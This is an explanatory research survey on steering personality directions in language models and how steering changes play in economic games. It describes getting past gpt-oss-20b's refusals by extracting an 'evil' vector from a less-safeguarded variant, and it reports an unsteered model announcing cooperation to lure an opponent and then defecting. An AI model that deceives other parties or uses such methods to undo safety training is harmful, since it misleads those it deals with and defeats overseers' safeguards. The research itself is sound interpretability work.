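# Steering personality traits in language models: effects on strategic play

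## What is being steered, and which games are used to test it?

Personality steering changes how a large language model (LLM) behaves by adding a fixed vector to the numbers it computes while it writes. The vector represents a trait such as agreeableness or altruism, and the prompt and the trained model stay the same. Since 2025, a few groups have tested steered models in games that economists and psychologists use to study cooperation among people: prisoner's dilemmas, games about dividing money, trust games, public-goods games and negotiations. It is still unclear whether the vector changes what a model chooses as well as how it talks, and whether it does so more reliably than describing a personality in the prompt.

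An LLM takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An LLM agent is an LLM inside a program that treats its output as an action. The program describes a situation, finds a move such as "defect" or "40 dollars" in the reply, carries it out and reports the result in the next prompt. Sun and Zhang (2026) point out in *Persona Vectors in Games* that such agents increasingly act on behalf of human users in strategic environments, where the best move depends on what others do.

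### Activations, prompts and steering

Current LLMs are mostly transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that turns up repeatedly in this research, has 32 of them, and Qwen 2.5-7B, the model Sun and Zhang use, has 28. For each token the model keeps a running vector of a few thousand numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes an update from it and adds the update back:

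$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{update}^{(l)}$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Unlike the model's weights, which stay the same after training, activations depend on the text, and the model computes new ones for each token.

The usual way to give an agent a personality is a persona prompt, an instruction in the text it receives. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a very short one. Its two prompts are identical except that one addresses the model as "a generous decision maker" and the other as "a selfish decision maker".

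Activation steering leaves the text alone. While the model generates its answer, the researcher replaces the activation vector $h$ at one or more layers with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the trait direction, a vector associated with more or less of a trait, and $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. A positive coefficient pushes toward the trait, a negative one pushes away from it, and a larger number pushes harder. At zero the model runs as usual.

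A persona prompt also changes the model's activations, since the model computes them from the text, but the prompt's writer cannot choose which activations change or by how much. The instruction also appears in the text the model reads, alongside the rules of the game and whatever the opponent has said. With steering, the researcher sets the change directly and can increase it in small steps. Sun and Zhang object that persona prompts treat the model as a black box and offer little insight into what produces the change in behaviour.

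### What counts as a trait

*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) uses a standard definition of personality traits as descriptions of "relatively stable patterns of emotion, motivation, cognition, and behavior". Of these, only behaviour can be observed in a language model, so a model's "trait" here means a pattern in what it writes and chooses, with no claim about inner experience. A model steered toward neuroticism writes more anxious sentences, but its choices in a game cannot settle whether it feels anxious.

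The Big Five is the standard five-factor description of human personality. Its factors are openness (engagement with ideas, learning and imagination), conscientiousness (commitment to work, along with scruples and caution), extraversion (engagement in social life), agreeableness, and neuroticism (a disposition to anxiety, anger, shame and other distress). Agreeableness matters most for strategic play. Thielmann and colleagues use a definition of it as the motivation to cooperate, rather than act selfishly, in conflicts over resources, which comes very close to describing the games themselves. If a model steered toward agreeableness cooperates more, part of that result follows from what the word means. The size of the change and what else changes with it are more interesting. Altruism, which Sun and Zhang steer directly, is one of the narrower facets that psychologists place under agreeableness.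 *In Your Face(t)* lists it with trust and sympathy.

The dark triad is a set of three socially aversive traits that psychologists usually measure together. Machiavellianism involves duplicity, a cynical disregard for morality and a focus on personal gain. Narcissism combines a grandiose self-image with entitlement, a lack of empathy and a need for admiration. Psychopathy involves persistent antisocial behaviour, little empathy or remorse, and either disinhibition or boldness.

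Thielmann and colleagues report that people's behaviour in the same game on two occasions correlates at around .70 to .80, while their behaviour in two different games correlates at only around .40. So a person's generosity in a dictator game only moderately predicts their generosity as the investor in a trust game. It would therefore be odd to require a trait direction in a model to have the same effect in every game.

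### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong, Lye and colleagues, 2025) states the payoffs as years in prison, so lower numbers are better.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
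|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 5, B: 0 |
| A defects | A: 0, B: 5 | A: 3, B: 3 |

If B cooperates, A serves 1 year by cooperating and none by defecting. If B defects, A serves 5 years by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Defecting is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. The same is true for B. If both players follow this reasoning, they serve 3 years each, although they would have served only 1 each if both had cooperated.

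Repeating the game changes A's calculation because B's later moves can depend on A's earlier ones. Suppose B cooperates until A first defects and then defects in every remaining round. Over ten rounds, A serves a total of 10 years by always cooperating and 27 years by always defecting, with no time served for the first round and 3 years for each of the other nine.

But if both players know that round ten is the last, A does best to defect in it, because B has no later round in which to punish A. B can reason the same way, so both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine. That gives both a reason to defect in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation can still be A's best choice if the end is uncertain. Let $p$ be the chance that another round follows the current one. Against the same unforgiving B, A serves an average of $1 + p + p^2 + \dots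 = 1/(1-p)$ years by always cooperating. If A defects now, A serves no time for this round and 3 years for each later one, an average of $3p/(1-p)$ years. A therefore serves less time by cooperating when $3p > 1$, which means the chance of another round is greater than one in three.

In one of their set-ups, Ong and colleagues pair the model with a player that always cooperates, always defects or moves at random. None of these opponents reacts to what the model does, so defecting gives the model a shorter prison sentence in every round. Over ten rounds against the player that always defects, a model that always cooperates gets 50 years and one that always defects gets 30. The exploitability rate is how often the model cooperates with that player. The model sees only a record of past rounds, so some early cooperation is a reasonable way to find out how the opponent plays, but continuing to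 cooperate in the later rounds is harder to justify.

### Games about money

The dictator game is the simplest of the standard games. One player, the dictator, receives a sum, say 100 units, and decides how much to give to an anonymous recipient. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing. Because the recipient cannot respond, the game measures only generosity, not trust, vengefulness or the ability to predict others.

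In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of the 100 units, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this will offer almost nothing. *Economic and social values in the brain* treats both players' behaviour as a measure of fairness preferences, but the proposer's behaviour is ambiguous, because an offer of 50 may come from a sense of fairness or from fear of rejection. For the responder, Zhang and colleagues record the smallest offer the model would accept.

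In the trust game, an investor sends any part of an endowment to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If an investor with 100 units sends 40, the trustee receives 120. Returning half leaves the investor with 120 and the trustee with 60, while returning nothing leaves the investor with 60. A selfish trustee returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing, so neither player gains from the tripling. Sending money therefore reflects both goodwill and a belief about the trustee.

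The public-goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Each of $n$ players has an endowment $e$ and puts some amount $c_i$ into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by $m$ and divides it equally among everyone, whatever each player put in. Player $i$ ends up with

$$e - c_i + \frac{m}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j, \qquad 1 < m < n.$$

With four players, 10 units each and $m = 2$, each player receives half a unit for every unit in the pot. So a contributor loses half a unit for every unit they put in, while the other three players gain 1.5 units in total.

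| What the four players do | A contributor ends with | A non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute 10 | 20 | – |
| Three contribute 10, one nothing | 15 | 25 |
| One contributes 10, three nothing | 5 | 15 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 10 |

A player is always 5 units better off contributing nothing, but the group does best when everyone contributes everything. This conflict arises because $m$ is between 1 and $n$. If $m$ were above $n$, each unit contributed would return more than one unit to the giver, so even selfish players would contribute. If $m$ were below 1, contributions would reduce the group's total payoff.

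Sun and Zhang add two less common games. In one, two agents harvest fish from a shared lake whose stock collapses if they take more than 100 between them. In the other, the model has caused the other agent to lose 100 dollars and decides how much to pay in reparation.

### What personality predicts when people play

Researchers expected traits to matter here because of evidence from humans. Ong and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee, in which more agreeable people cooperated more in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The broadest check on such findings is a meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues, which pools 770 studies across six types of game. More than half of its effect sizes came from unpublished data, and its tests found little evidence of publication bias. The traits' correlations with prosocial behaviour across all games, corrected for measurement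 error, are as follows.

| Trait | Independent samples | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 128 | .12 | .10 to .14 |
| Openness | 164 | .07 | .05 to .08 |
| Conscientiousness | 158 | about 0 | −.02 to .01 |
| Extraversion | 173 | about 0 | −.01 to .01 |
| Neuroticism | 115 | about 0 | −.02 to .02 |
| Altruism | 31 | .11 | .08 to .14 |
| Machiavellianism | 43 | −.16 | −.21 to −.12 |
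| Psychopathy | 31 | −.16 | −.22 to −.10 |
| Narcissism | 38 | −.11 | −.18 to −.04 |

These correlations are small. Agreeableness, at .12, accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in how people play, and a correlation of −.16 corresponds to about 2.6%. The ranking of the Big Five does look solid, though. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior: A Multilevel Meta-Analysis* (Kline et al., 2017) pooled 15 experiments with nearly 2,500 observations and also found positive links for agreeableness and openness and none for the other three.

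Thielmann and colleagues' explanation is that a trait can affect behavior only when the game offers a way to express it, such as a chance to exploit somebody or to pay them back. None of these games offers an obvious way to express extraversion. They all offer a way to express agreeableness, but its correlation ranges from .16 for giving in the dictator game to .07 in social dilemmas, which include the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game. The correlation for Machiavellianism is −.20 for dictators and −.02 for ultimatum responders, who have nobody to exploit.

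Thielmann and colleagues found that agreeableness predicts cooperation better when the conflict between players' interests is sharper. A common index of this conflict in the prisoner's dilemma divides the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the gap between a player's best and worst outcomes, and a lower value means more conflict. The prison sentences above give (3 − 1)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. Thielmann and colleagues' studies also average 0.4, so the game that Ong and colleagues chose has a typical level of conflict.

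Dark traits may overlap more than one would expect from their names. In ten studies with 10,474 participants and eight games, Hilbig and Thielmann (2025) found that the common core of all dark traits predicted antisocial choices in every game, and that the individual traits predicted them almost entirely because of that core. If models have learned something similar from human writing, steering toward Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy could have much the same effect in a game.

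This evidence is a better guide to the direction of a steering effect than to its size. The human figures compare different people, nearly all of whom rated their own personalities on questionnaires. Steering intervenes on a single model at a strength the researcher chooses, so a large coefficient could produce a change far bigger than any difference between an agreeable person and a disagreeable one.

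Human dictators give away about 28% of their endowment on average, according to a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel that Zhang and colleagues cite. In *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, investors in the trust game sent a little over half of what they had, trustees returned about half of the tripled sum, and members of public-goods groups contributed about half. With no persona and no steering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 46.4% in Zhang and colleagues' dictator game, while Qwen 2.5-7B gave about 15 dollars out of 100 in Sun and Zhang's version. Llama can give only slightly more before it reaches an even split, while Qwen can give much more. This difference alone could make the same trait direction look weak in Llama and strong in Qwen.

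## How is a trait direction found and added to a model?

Researchers look for a direction in the residual stream because usually no single number there represents a trait such as agreeableness or altruism. They find the direction by comparing the model's activations on text that shows the trait with its activations on text that doesn't. They do this by subtracting one average from the other, by principal component analysis, or with a second network that splits activations into parts.

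### Mean difference

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in a 2025 paper. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, DeepLearning.AI's account of their work, describes a pipeline that needs only a trait's name and a short description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, uses the description to write pairs of opposing instructions, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also writes 40 neutral questions, for example about how people should treat animals. The model under study then answers each question ten times under each instruction. *PERSONA*, by Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reuses this pipeline for the Big Five, with five pairs of instructions. Half of the questions are for building the vector and the other half for testing it. With ten answers per question and instruction, the vector would be built from 1,000 answers under each of the two kinds of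 instruction.

Some of these answers will not show what the instruction asked for, because models ignore instructions or refuse them. A judge model therefore reads every answer and scores it for the trait from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang, who build their altruism vector in much the same way, keep a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scores at least 50 and the other one less than 50. They run the model over the remaining answers, record its activations at each layer and average them over all the tokens of each answer. The persona vector is the mean for the trait-showing answers minus the mean for the others:

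$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{positive}} - \bar{h}_{\text{negative}}$$

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers instead of a few thousand. If the positive mean is (2, 1, 0) and the negative mean is (0, 1, 1), then $v$ = (2, 0, −1). The second number is 1 in both means, so it cancels. It might reflect that all the answers are in English, which has nothing to do with altruism. But subtraction only removes what the two sets of answers share. If the altruistic answers were also longer or more enthusiastic, the vector would partly represent length and enthusiasm too.

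Sun and Zhang describe altruistic responses as ones that benefit other people, "often at a cost or risk to the speaker", without expecting anything in return. Their questions are 50 moral dilemmas about topics such as charitable giving, helping coworkers and volunteering. The vector comes from prose about helping people, so if it changes how many dollars a model gives away in a dictator game, its effect extends to a different kind of task.

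The method fails when a model refuses to write the positive examples. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, refused to answer as an "evil" persona. They instead extracted the vector from a publicly available variant with much weaker safeguards and added it to the original model. The average evil score then reached about 62 out of 100, but with a spread of 44 points, so the vector worked on some questions and barely at all on others. Anyone looking for dark-triad directions in a safety-trained model may face the same problem.

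### Principal components

*Representation Engineering* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues, popularised an earlier recipe that also uses contrasting prompts. The researcher writes pairs of prompts that are as similar as possible except for the concept of interest, and records the model's activations for each prompt, by default at the last token. Subtracting the activations for one prompt in each pair from those for the other gives a set of difference vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the first principal component, the direction along which these vectors vary most. Zou and colleagues call this direction the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough to find it.

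PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, but it normally subtracts their average first, which can remove the trait direction. Take four difference vectors, two equal to (2, 1, −1) and two equal to (2, −1, −1). Their average is (2, 0, −1), the same direction as before. Subtracting it leaves variation only in the second number, so the first principal component is (0, 1, 0) instead of the trait direction. For traits of behaviour such as honesty, Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The four vectors become (2, 1, −1), (−2, −1, 1), (2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, 1), which average to zero and vary most along (2, 0, −1). PCA now recovers the right direction, but not its original length. The sign is also arbitrary, so the researcher has to check which way along the direction means more of the trait.

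Ong and colleagues use this method for their prisoner's dilemma experiments. They make two versions of each neutral, unfinished prompt by adding an opening sentence that gives the model's personality as either 100% or 0% of a Big Five trait. They subtract the activations within each pair and take the first principal component of the differences at each layer. The pairs contrast two short descriptions of a personality, and no judge checks whether the model then behaves as described.

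The direction of greatest variation also may not correspond to the trait. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) recorded activations from Llama 3.3 70B as it answered questions in the style of 406 fictional characters. The model had already filled in a 50-item questionnaire as each character, which gave Big Five scores for all of them. A linear regression from activations to scores gave a fairly separate direction for each trait. The directions of greatest variation, computed without the scores, tended to coincide across traits and were almost perpendicular to the regression directions at the last token. This calculation differs from PCA on matched pairs, but the result is a good reason to test a principal component before calling it agreeableness.

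Zou and colleagues also point out a weakness of fixed vectors: they push the model the same way whatever the input. In a repeated game, the push is the same after ten rounds of cooperation as after ten betrayals. They found that steering worked considerably better when they computed a new difference for each input by running it with both contrasting prompts. But this takes extra computation every time the model runs, and the game studies use fixed vectors.

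### Sparse autoencoder features

A model seems to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to separate these concepts. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from that list. Each position in the list is a feature, and the decoder gives each feature a direction in activation space. People, or more often other LLMs, label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

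The simplest way to pick a feature for steering is to search the feature labels for something like "generosity". But a label describes the text that activates a feature, and adding the feature to the model may have a different effect. The alternative is to compare two sets of outputs, as with a persona vector, and pick the features that differ most between them.

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, make this comparison for the Big Five in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compute mean activations for text high and low in a trait, pass both means through the encoder and subtract the results. The features with the largest positive differences go with the trait and those with the largest negative differences go against it. The steered activation is then

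$$h' = h + \sum_i \delta_i u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one, and $\delta_i$ is its weight. The weight is larger for features that differed more, positive for those that go with the trait and negative for those that go against it. So this is still activation steering, with a trait direction assembled from a few parts that a person can inspect.

*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) applies the idea to the dark triad in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model answered 140 items from psychological questionnaires, once with a manipulative, entitled persona and once with a prosocial one. The three features that best separated the two sets of answers were labeled "Manipulation and control", "Disregard for societal expectations" and "Acting without consequences". The study also steers with features chosen by their meaning, because the two selection methods may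 produce features with different effects.

The main advantage of autoencoder features over a mean difference is that researchers can inspect each feature and leave out any that are irrelevant, such as one that tracks exclamation marks. The disadvantage is that someone must first train an autoencoder for the chosen layer and model. Courtis and Hu steer at layer 19 partly because a trained autoencoder was already available there.

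### Adding the direction

Sun and Zhang write the steering coefficient as $\beta$ rather than $\alpha$, which makes the steering equation $h' = h + \beta v$. With the vector from above, $v$ = (2, 0, −1), an activation of $h$ = (1, 1, 1) and $\beta$ = 0.5, the model continues its computation from

$$h' = (1, 1, 1) + 0.5 \times (2, 0, -1) = (2, 1, 0.5)$$

Sun and Zhang measure how much of the trait direction an activation contains by its projection onto $v$, which they calculate by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. This gives 1×2 + 1×0 + 1×(−1) = 1 before steering and 2×2 + 1×0 + 0.5×(−1) = 3.5 afterwards.

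Projections are useful for monitoring an unsteered model. Chen and colleagues found that the closer a model's activations after the last prompt token were to the persona vector, the more of the trait appeared in its answer. In a steered model, however, the projection at that layer has to rise, because

$$h' \cdot v = h \cdot v + \beta \lVert v \rVert^2$$

where $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of the vector, or its norm. Here $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is 2² + 0² + (−1)² = 5, and half of that is the increase of 2.5. The calculation would come out the same if $v$ had no effect whatever on what the model writes. Only the output can show whether steering has worked.

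### Which layer, which tokens and how much?

Most groups steer in the middle or later layers of the network. According to Courtis and Hu, this is because early layers mainly deal with the surface form of the text, while the last ones specialise in predicting the next token. Feng and colleagues tested this on the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by adding each of their ten Big Five vectors at five different layers with a coefficient of 1.

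| Layer | Average trait score (0–100) | Score for "careless" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 56.9 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| 25 | 56.7 | 17.5 |

Layer 20 clearly works best, and Sun and Zhang use the same layer of a Qwen 2.5-7B model. Some of the gap between layers could come from the size of the added vector, since mean-difference vectors can be longer at some layers than at others. The best layer also varies between models. Zeng and colleagues most often got the strongest effects at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B but at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Ong and colleagues steer every layer from the twentieth-last to the fifth-last, and these additions accumulate in the residual stream.

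Researchers choose which tokens to extract a direction from and which to add it to. To extract it, they can use the activations at the last token of the prompt, or average them over the prompt or over the response. Frising and Balcells tried all three, and averaging over the prompt gave the most reliable steering. Most groups add the direction at every token the model generates, so in a game where the model reasons before it answers, steering affects the reasoning as well as the final "cooperate" or "defect". Frising and Balcells instead add theirs only at the last token of the prompt, but at all layers.

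Researchers generally try a range of coefficients and stop when the output becomes incoherent. These ranges vary greatly between studies. One of the largest gaps is in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which steers two models of about the same size toward emotions.

| Study | Model | Direction | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frising and Balcells | Llama 3.3 70B | Regression | Up to 0.4, then gibberish |
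| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b | Mean difference | 0 to 2.5 |
| Ong and colleagues | Mistral-Nemo (12B) | First principal component | 3.5 |
| Sun and Zhang | Qwen 2.5-7B | Mean difference | −5 to 5 |
| *Psychological Steering in LLMs* | Gemma3-4B | Linear probe, last token | 50 to 80 |
| *Psychological Steering in LLMs* | Qwen3-4B | Linear probe, last token | 1 to 3 |

Steering coefficients can't be compared directly between models, because each one multiplies a vector and the vectors have different lengths. Gemma3-4B's coefficient was 200 times Llama's, but this doesn't mean the steering was 200 times stronger. In the three-number example, $v$ has a length of √5, or about 2.24, so a coefficient of 0.5 moves the activation by 1.12. If $v$ were first scaled to a length of one, the same change would require a coefficient of 1.12. Even within one model, coefficients for different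 probes can't be compared directly. On Qwen3-4B, a coefficient of 3 with one probe and 40 with another both lowered coherence to 1.9 on a five-point scale, from 4.3 without steering.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) scales every vector to length one for this reason. That helps, but activations also differ in length between layers and models. A push of length 1 is large if the activation has a length of 2 and negligible if it has a length of 100. The most useful figure would be $|\beta| \lVert v \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$, the size of the push relative to the activation, together with the number of layers and tokens that receive it. In the example, this ratio is 1.12/1.73, or about 65%. Without such figures, comparing coefficients between studies is nearly meaningless, although comparing different coefficients for the same vector in the same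 model is fine.

### Steering toward a trait and away from it

Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy (flattering the user and agreeing too readily) and hallucination (making things up) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a vector while the model wrote its answers increased the trait, and subtracting it reduced the trait. Both also reduced general capability somewhat. Sun and Zhang cite a further finding that steering toward a trait generally works better than steering away from it.

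Part of the reason may be that a well-trained assistant rarely shows these traits, which leaves much more room to raise them than to lower them. This explanation fits the scores from Feng and colleagues, who built a separate vector for each end of the five dimensions and had a judge score the steered answers from 0 to 100.

| Vector | Coefficient −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate (high agreeableness) | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
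| Self-interested (low agreeableness) | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable (high conscientiousness) | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing (high extraversion) | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous (high neuroticism) | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |

The model already shows "dependable" almost to the maximum. Steering toward the trait does nothing, and steering away from it lowers the score by about 25 points, which is the opposite of the pattern Chen and colleagues reported. The room left on the scale doesn't fully explain how far a trait moves, because "self-interested" starts nearly as low as "careless" but hardly moves. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Whatever the cause, a vector that barely makes a model sound selfish is an unpromising way to make it play games selfishly.

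Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern across 53 traits. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering with the largest coefficient added no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful or collaborative, were natural in both models. Scores for exaggerated and undesirable styles, such as hyperbole, changed the most. The models differed a lot on 19 general traits, including the Big Five. Of these 19, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length, so some of the changes could come from disturbing the model in general.

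### Big Five directions

*The Steerable Self* compares activation addition with two other interventions in small instruction-tuned Llama models. Activation addition is steering with a mean difference, as in persona vectors. Probe steering adds a vector too, but takes it from a linear model trained to predict the trait from activations. Directional ablation removes whatever the activation already contains of the trait direction:

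$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

In the three-number example, ablation turns (1, 1, 1) into (0.6, 1, 1.2), whose projection onto $v$ is zero. Ablation has no coefficient to increase, so it can't push the projection past zero in either direction.

Activation addition gave the most consistent dose-response for both high and low levels of the traits, and raised the average judge score by about 25% at the best layer. Probe steering and ablation did not change behaviour reliably. Probe steering may have failed because regression selects a direction only for how well it predicts a trait, and the model may not use that direction when it writes. This result may not extend to large models or other tasks, since Frising and Balcells successfully steered Llama 3.3 70B with a regression direction when it had to choose from a list.

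Sheta's *Not Neurotic Enough!* appears to report a fuller version of the same comparison, so the two should not count as independent evidence. Steering changed agreeableness and extraversion most reliably, while neuroticism was hard to shift in either direction. The agreeableness result is encouraging for work on cooperation, where that trait is of most interest. The difficulty with neuroticism is probably specific to those models, because Feng and colleagues' "nervous" vector raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 13 to nearly 97.

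Feng and colleagues' main claim in *PERSONA* is that one can scale, add and subtract Big Five directions like ordinary vectors. This would be easiest if the directions were orthogonal (at right angles), because adding one to an activation would then leave the activation's projection onto the others unchanged. For instance, adding (0, 3, 0) doesn't change the projection onto (2, 0, −1). The real vectors are close to orthogonal, with some exceptions. Opposite ends of a dimension point in roughly opposite directions, as they should, but "nervous" and "careless" overlap, perhaps because the two often appear together in human writing.

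To test the arithmetic, Feng and colleagues turned a 44-item Big Five questionnaire into scenarios and had a judge rate the steered model's responses. For most vectors, the rating rose almost linearly with the coefficient, with correlations above .9. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. On PersonalityBench, an independent set of about 90 situational questions per trait, their steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 9.60, compared with 9.61 for a model fine-tuned for each personality and 8.39 for a prompt with a single adjective. For agreeableness alone, the one-adjective prompt scored slightly higher than steering, at 9.72 against 9.69.

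Adding two trait vectors together does not reliably produce both traits. Zeng and colleagues combined all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, using a coefficient of 2.5 for each trait. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and in the other 40 both fell by more than 20 points compared with steering for either one alone. In all 40 of those pairs, both traits were steerable. These conditions were harsh, because a single vector at 2.5 is already strong and the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is about 41% longer than either. Smaller coefficients might combine better, but an agent designer who wants an agreeable and assertive negotiator, for example, would still have to test that combination.

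### Sounding agreeable and playing agreeably

Nearly all of these results come from a judge model rating how compassionate or outgoing an answer is. Feng and colleagues compared judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which gave almost identical scores to the same answers. This is decent evidence that the steered text sounds different, but it isn't evidence of what the model would do with 100 dollars.

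Even the scenario version of the questionnaire has this limitation. Feng and colleagues adapted it because the traits LLMs report in questionnaires often don't match their behaviour, but the judge still rates a written response, with no payoffs at stake. A vector could make words like "together" and "kind" more likely without affecting how the model weighs three years in prison against five, or it could do the reverse. In Frising and Balcells's study, steering reliably changed which statements the model picked from a list but had little influence on open-ended writing. Picking from a list is closer to a move in a game, although these statements were self-descriptions such as "I make friends easily".

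A model's rated personality can differ widely from its choices even without steering. Feng and colleagues' judge rated unsteered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 90.8 out of 100 for compassion, yet in Sun and Zhang's dictator game, unsteered Qwen 2.5-7B kept most of the money. Sun and Zhang therefore record the judge's rating and the model's decision separately. In some of their games, steering the model more strongly toward forgiveness made it sound more forgiving but made its choices less forgiving.

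## Does trait steering change play in the prisoner's dilemma?

Steering can change a model's choices in the prisoner's dilemma as well as how it talks. In 2025, one group made a 12-billion-parameter model far more cooperative by steering it toward agreeableness, and in a separate study, steering with individual sparse autoencoder features shifted the choices of three smaller models. But neither experiment rules out that the vectors only made one answer word more likely, and later work suggests this is a serious problem.

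### Agreeable players

Ong and colleagues first tested three models without steering. The median cooperation rate was 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.10 for Gemma-2-9B, with Mistral-Nemo in between. They steered only Mistral-Nemo, pushing it toward or away from each Big Five trait with a coefficient of 3.5.

The prompt named the game, listed the prison sentences, summarised the earlier rounds and stated that the game was repeated, but not that it lasted ten rounds. The model therefore had no known last round to reason back from, so cooperation could make sense throughout. It reasoned step by step about the other player and the rounds ahead before answering "cooperate" or "defect".

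In the first set-up, the opponent was a simple program. The random opponent defected with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Ong and colleagues calculated four rates.

| Rate | Opponent | What it counts | Unsteered median | Agreeable median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troublemaking | Always cooperates | Defecting after the opponent cooperated | Above 0 | 0.00 |
| Exploitability | Always defects | Cooperating anyway | 0.00 | 0.44 |
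| Forgiveness | Random | Cooperating once the opponent cooperates after a defection | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Retaliation | Random | Defecting in response to a defection | 1.00 | 0.25 |

In the median case, unsteered Mistral-Nemo answered every defection with a defection and didn't return to cooperation when its opponent did. Steering it toward agreeableness reversed most of this behavior. These results are based on the model's moves, so they avoid the mismatch between ratings and choices that Sun and Zhang found with their forgiveness vector.

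Steering toward conscientiousness or openness also reduced the median troublemaking rate to zero, but agreeableness had the largest effect on the other three rates. The conscientiousness result is a little surprising, because Thielmann and colleagues found no correlation between that trait and prosocial behaviour in people. In the sample responses, the conscientious model justified cooperating as a consistent strategy with the best outcome for both prisoners, while the agreeable one wrote about "kindness and harmony".

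The agreeable model's play still depended somewhat on its opponent. A retaliation rate of 0.25 means it cooperated after about 75% of the random player's defections, but it cooperated in only 44% of rounds with the player that always defected. These are medians from different games, so the comparison is rough. But the two figures should have been much closer if the vector had simply made the model output "cooperate" regardless of the history.

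In the second set-up, the players talk before they move. Player B announces a random plan, the model announces its own plan and chooses an action, and B can then change its plan. Under B's rules, the "altruistic" version always ends up doing what the model announced, and the "selfish" version always ends up defecting. The model could therefore serve no time against the altruistic B by announcing cooperation and then defecting. Against the selfish B, its announcement makes no difference.

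Ong and colleagues define the lying rate as how often the model's action differs from its announcement.

| Steering | Altruistic B | Selfish B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Toward agreeableness | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Toward conscientiousness | 0.10 | 0.20 |

They conclude that these traits promote honesty. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that the model lied less because it cooperated more. In a sample response, the unsteered model announced cooperation to "lure" B into cooperating, and then defected. If most of its lies were like this, anything that made the model cooperate would also have removed them, whether or not it made the model care more about honesty. A better test would look only at the rounds in which the steered model defected, and count how often it had announced that it would.

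### Good for the group, bad for the player

In this game, cooperating always helps the other player more than it hurts the cooperator. If B cooperates, A's choice to cooperate rather than defect adds 1 year to A's sentence and takes 4 years off B's, so their combined total falls by 3 years. If B defects, the same choice adds 2 years to A's sentence and takes 3 years off B's, so the total still falls by 1 year, even though B exploits A.

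A model with an exploitability rate of 0.44 cooperates in 44% of rounds against a constant defector. It serves 5 years in each round when it cooperates and 3 when it defects, so its sentence is an average of 0.44 × 2 = 0.88 years longer per round than if it always defected. The opponent serves 3 years when the model defects and none when the model cooperates.

| Model's play against a constant defector | Model's years per round | Opponent's years per round | Joint total |
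|---|---|---|---|
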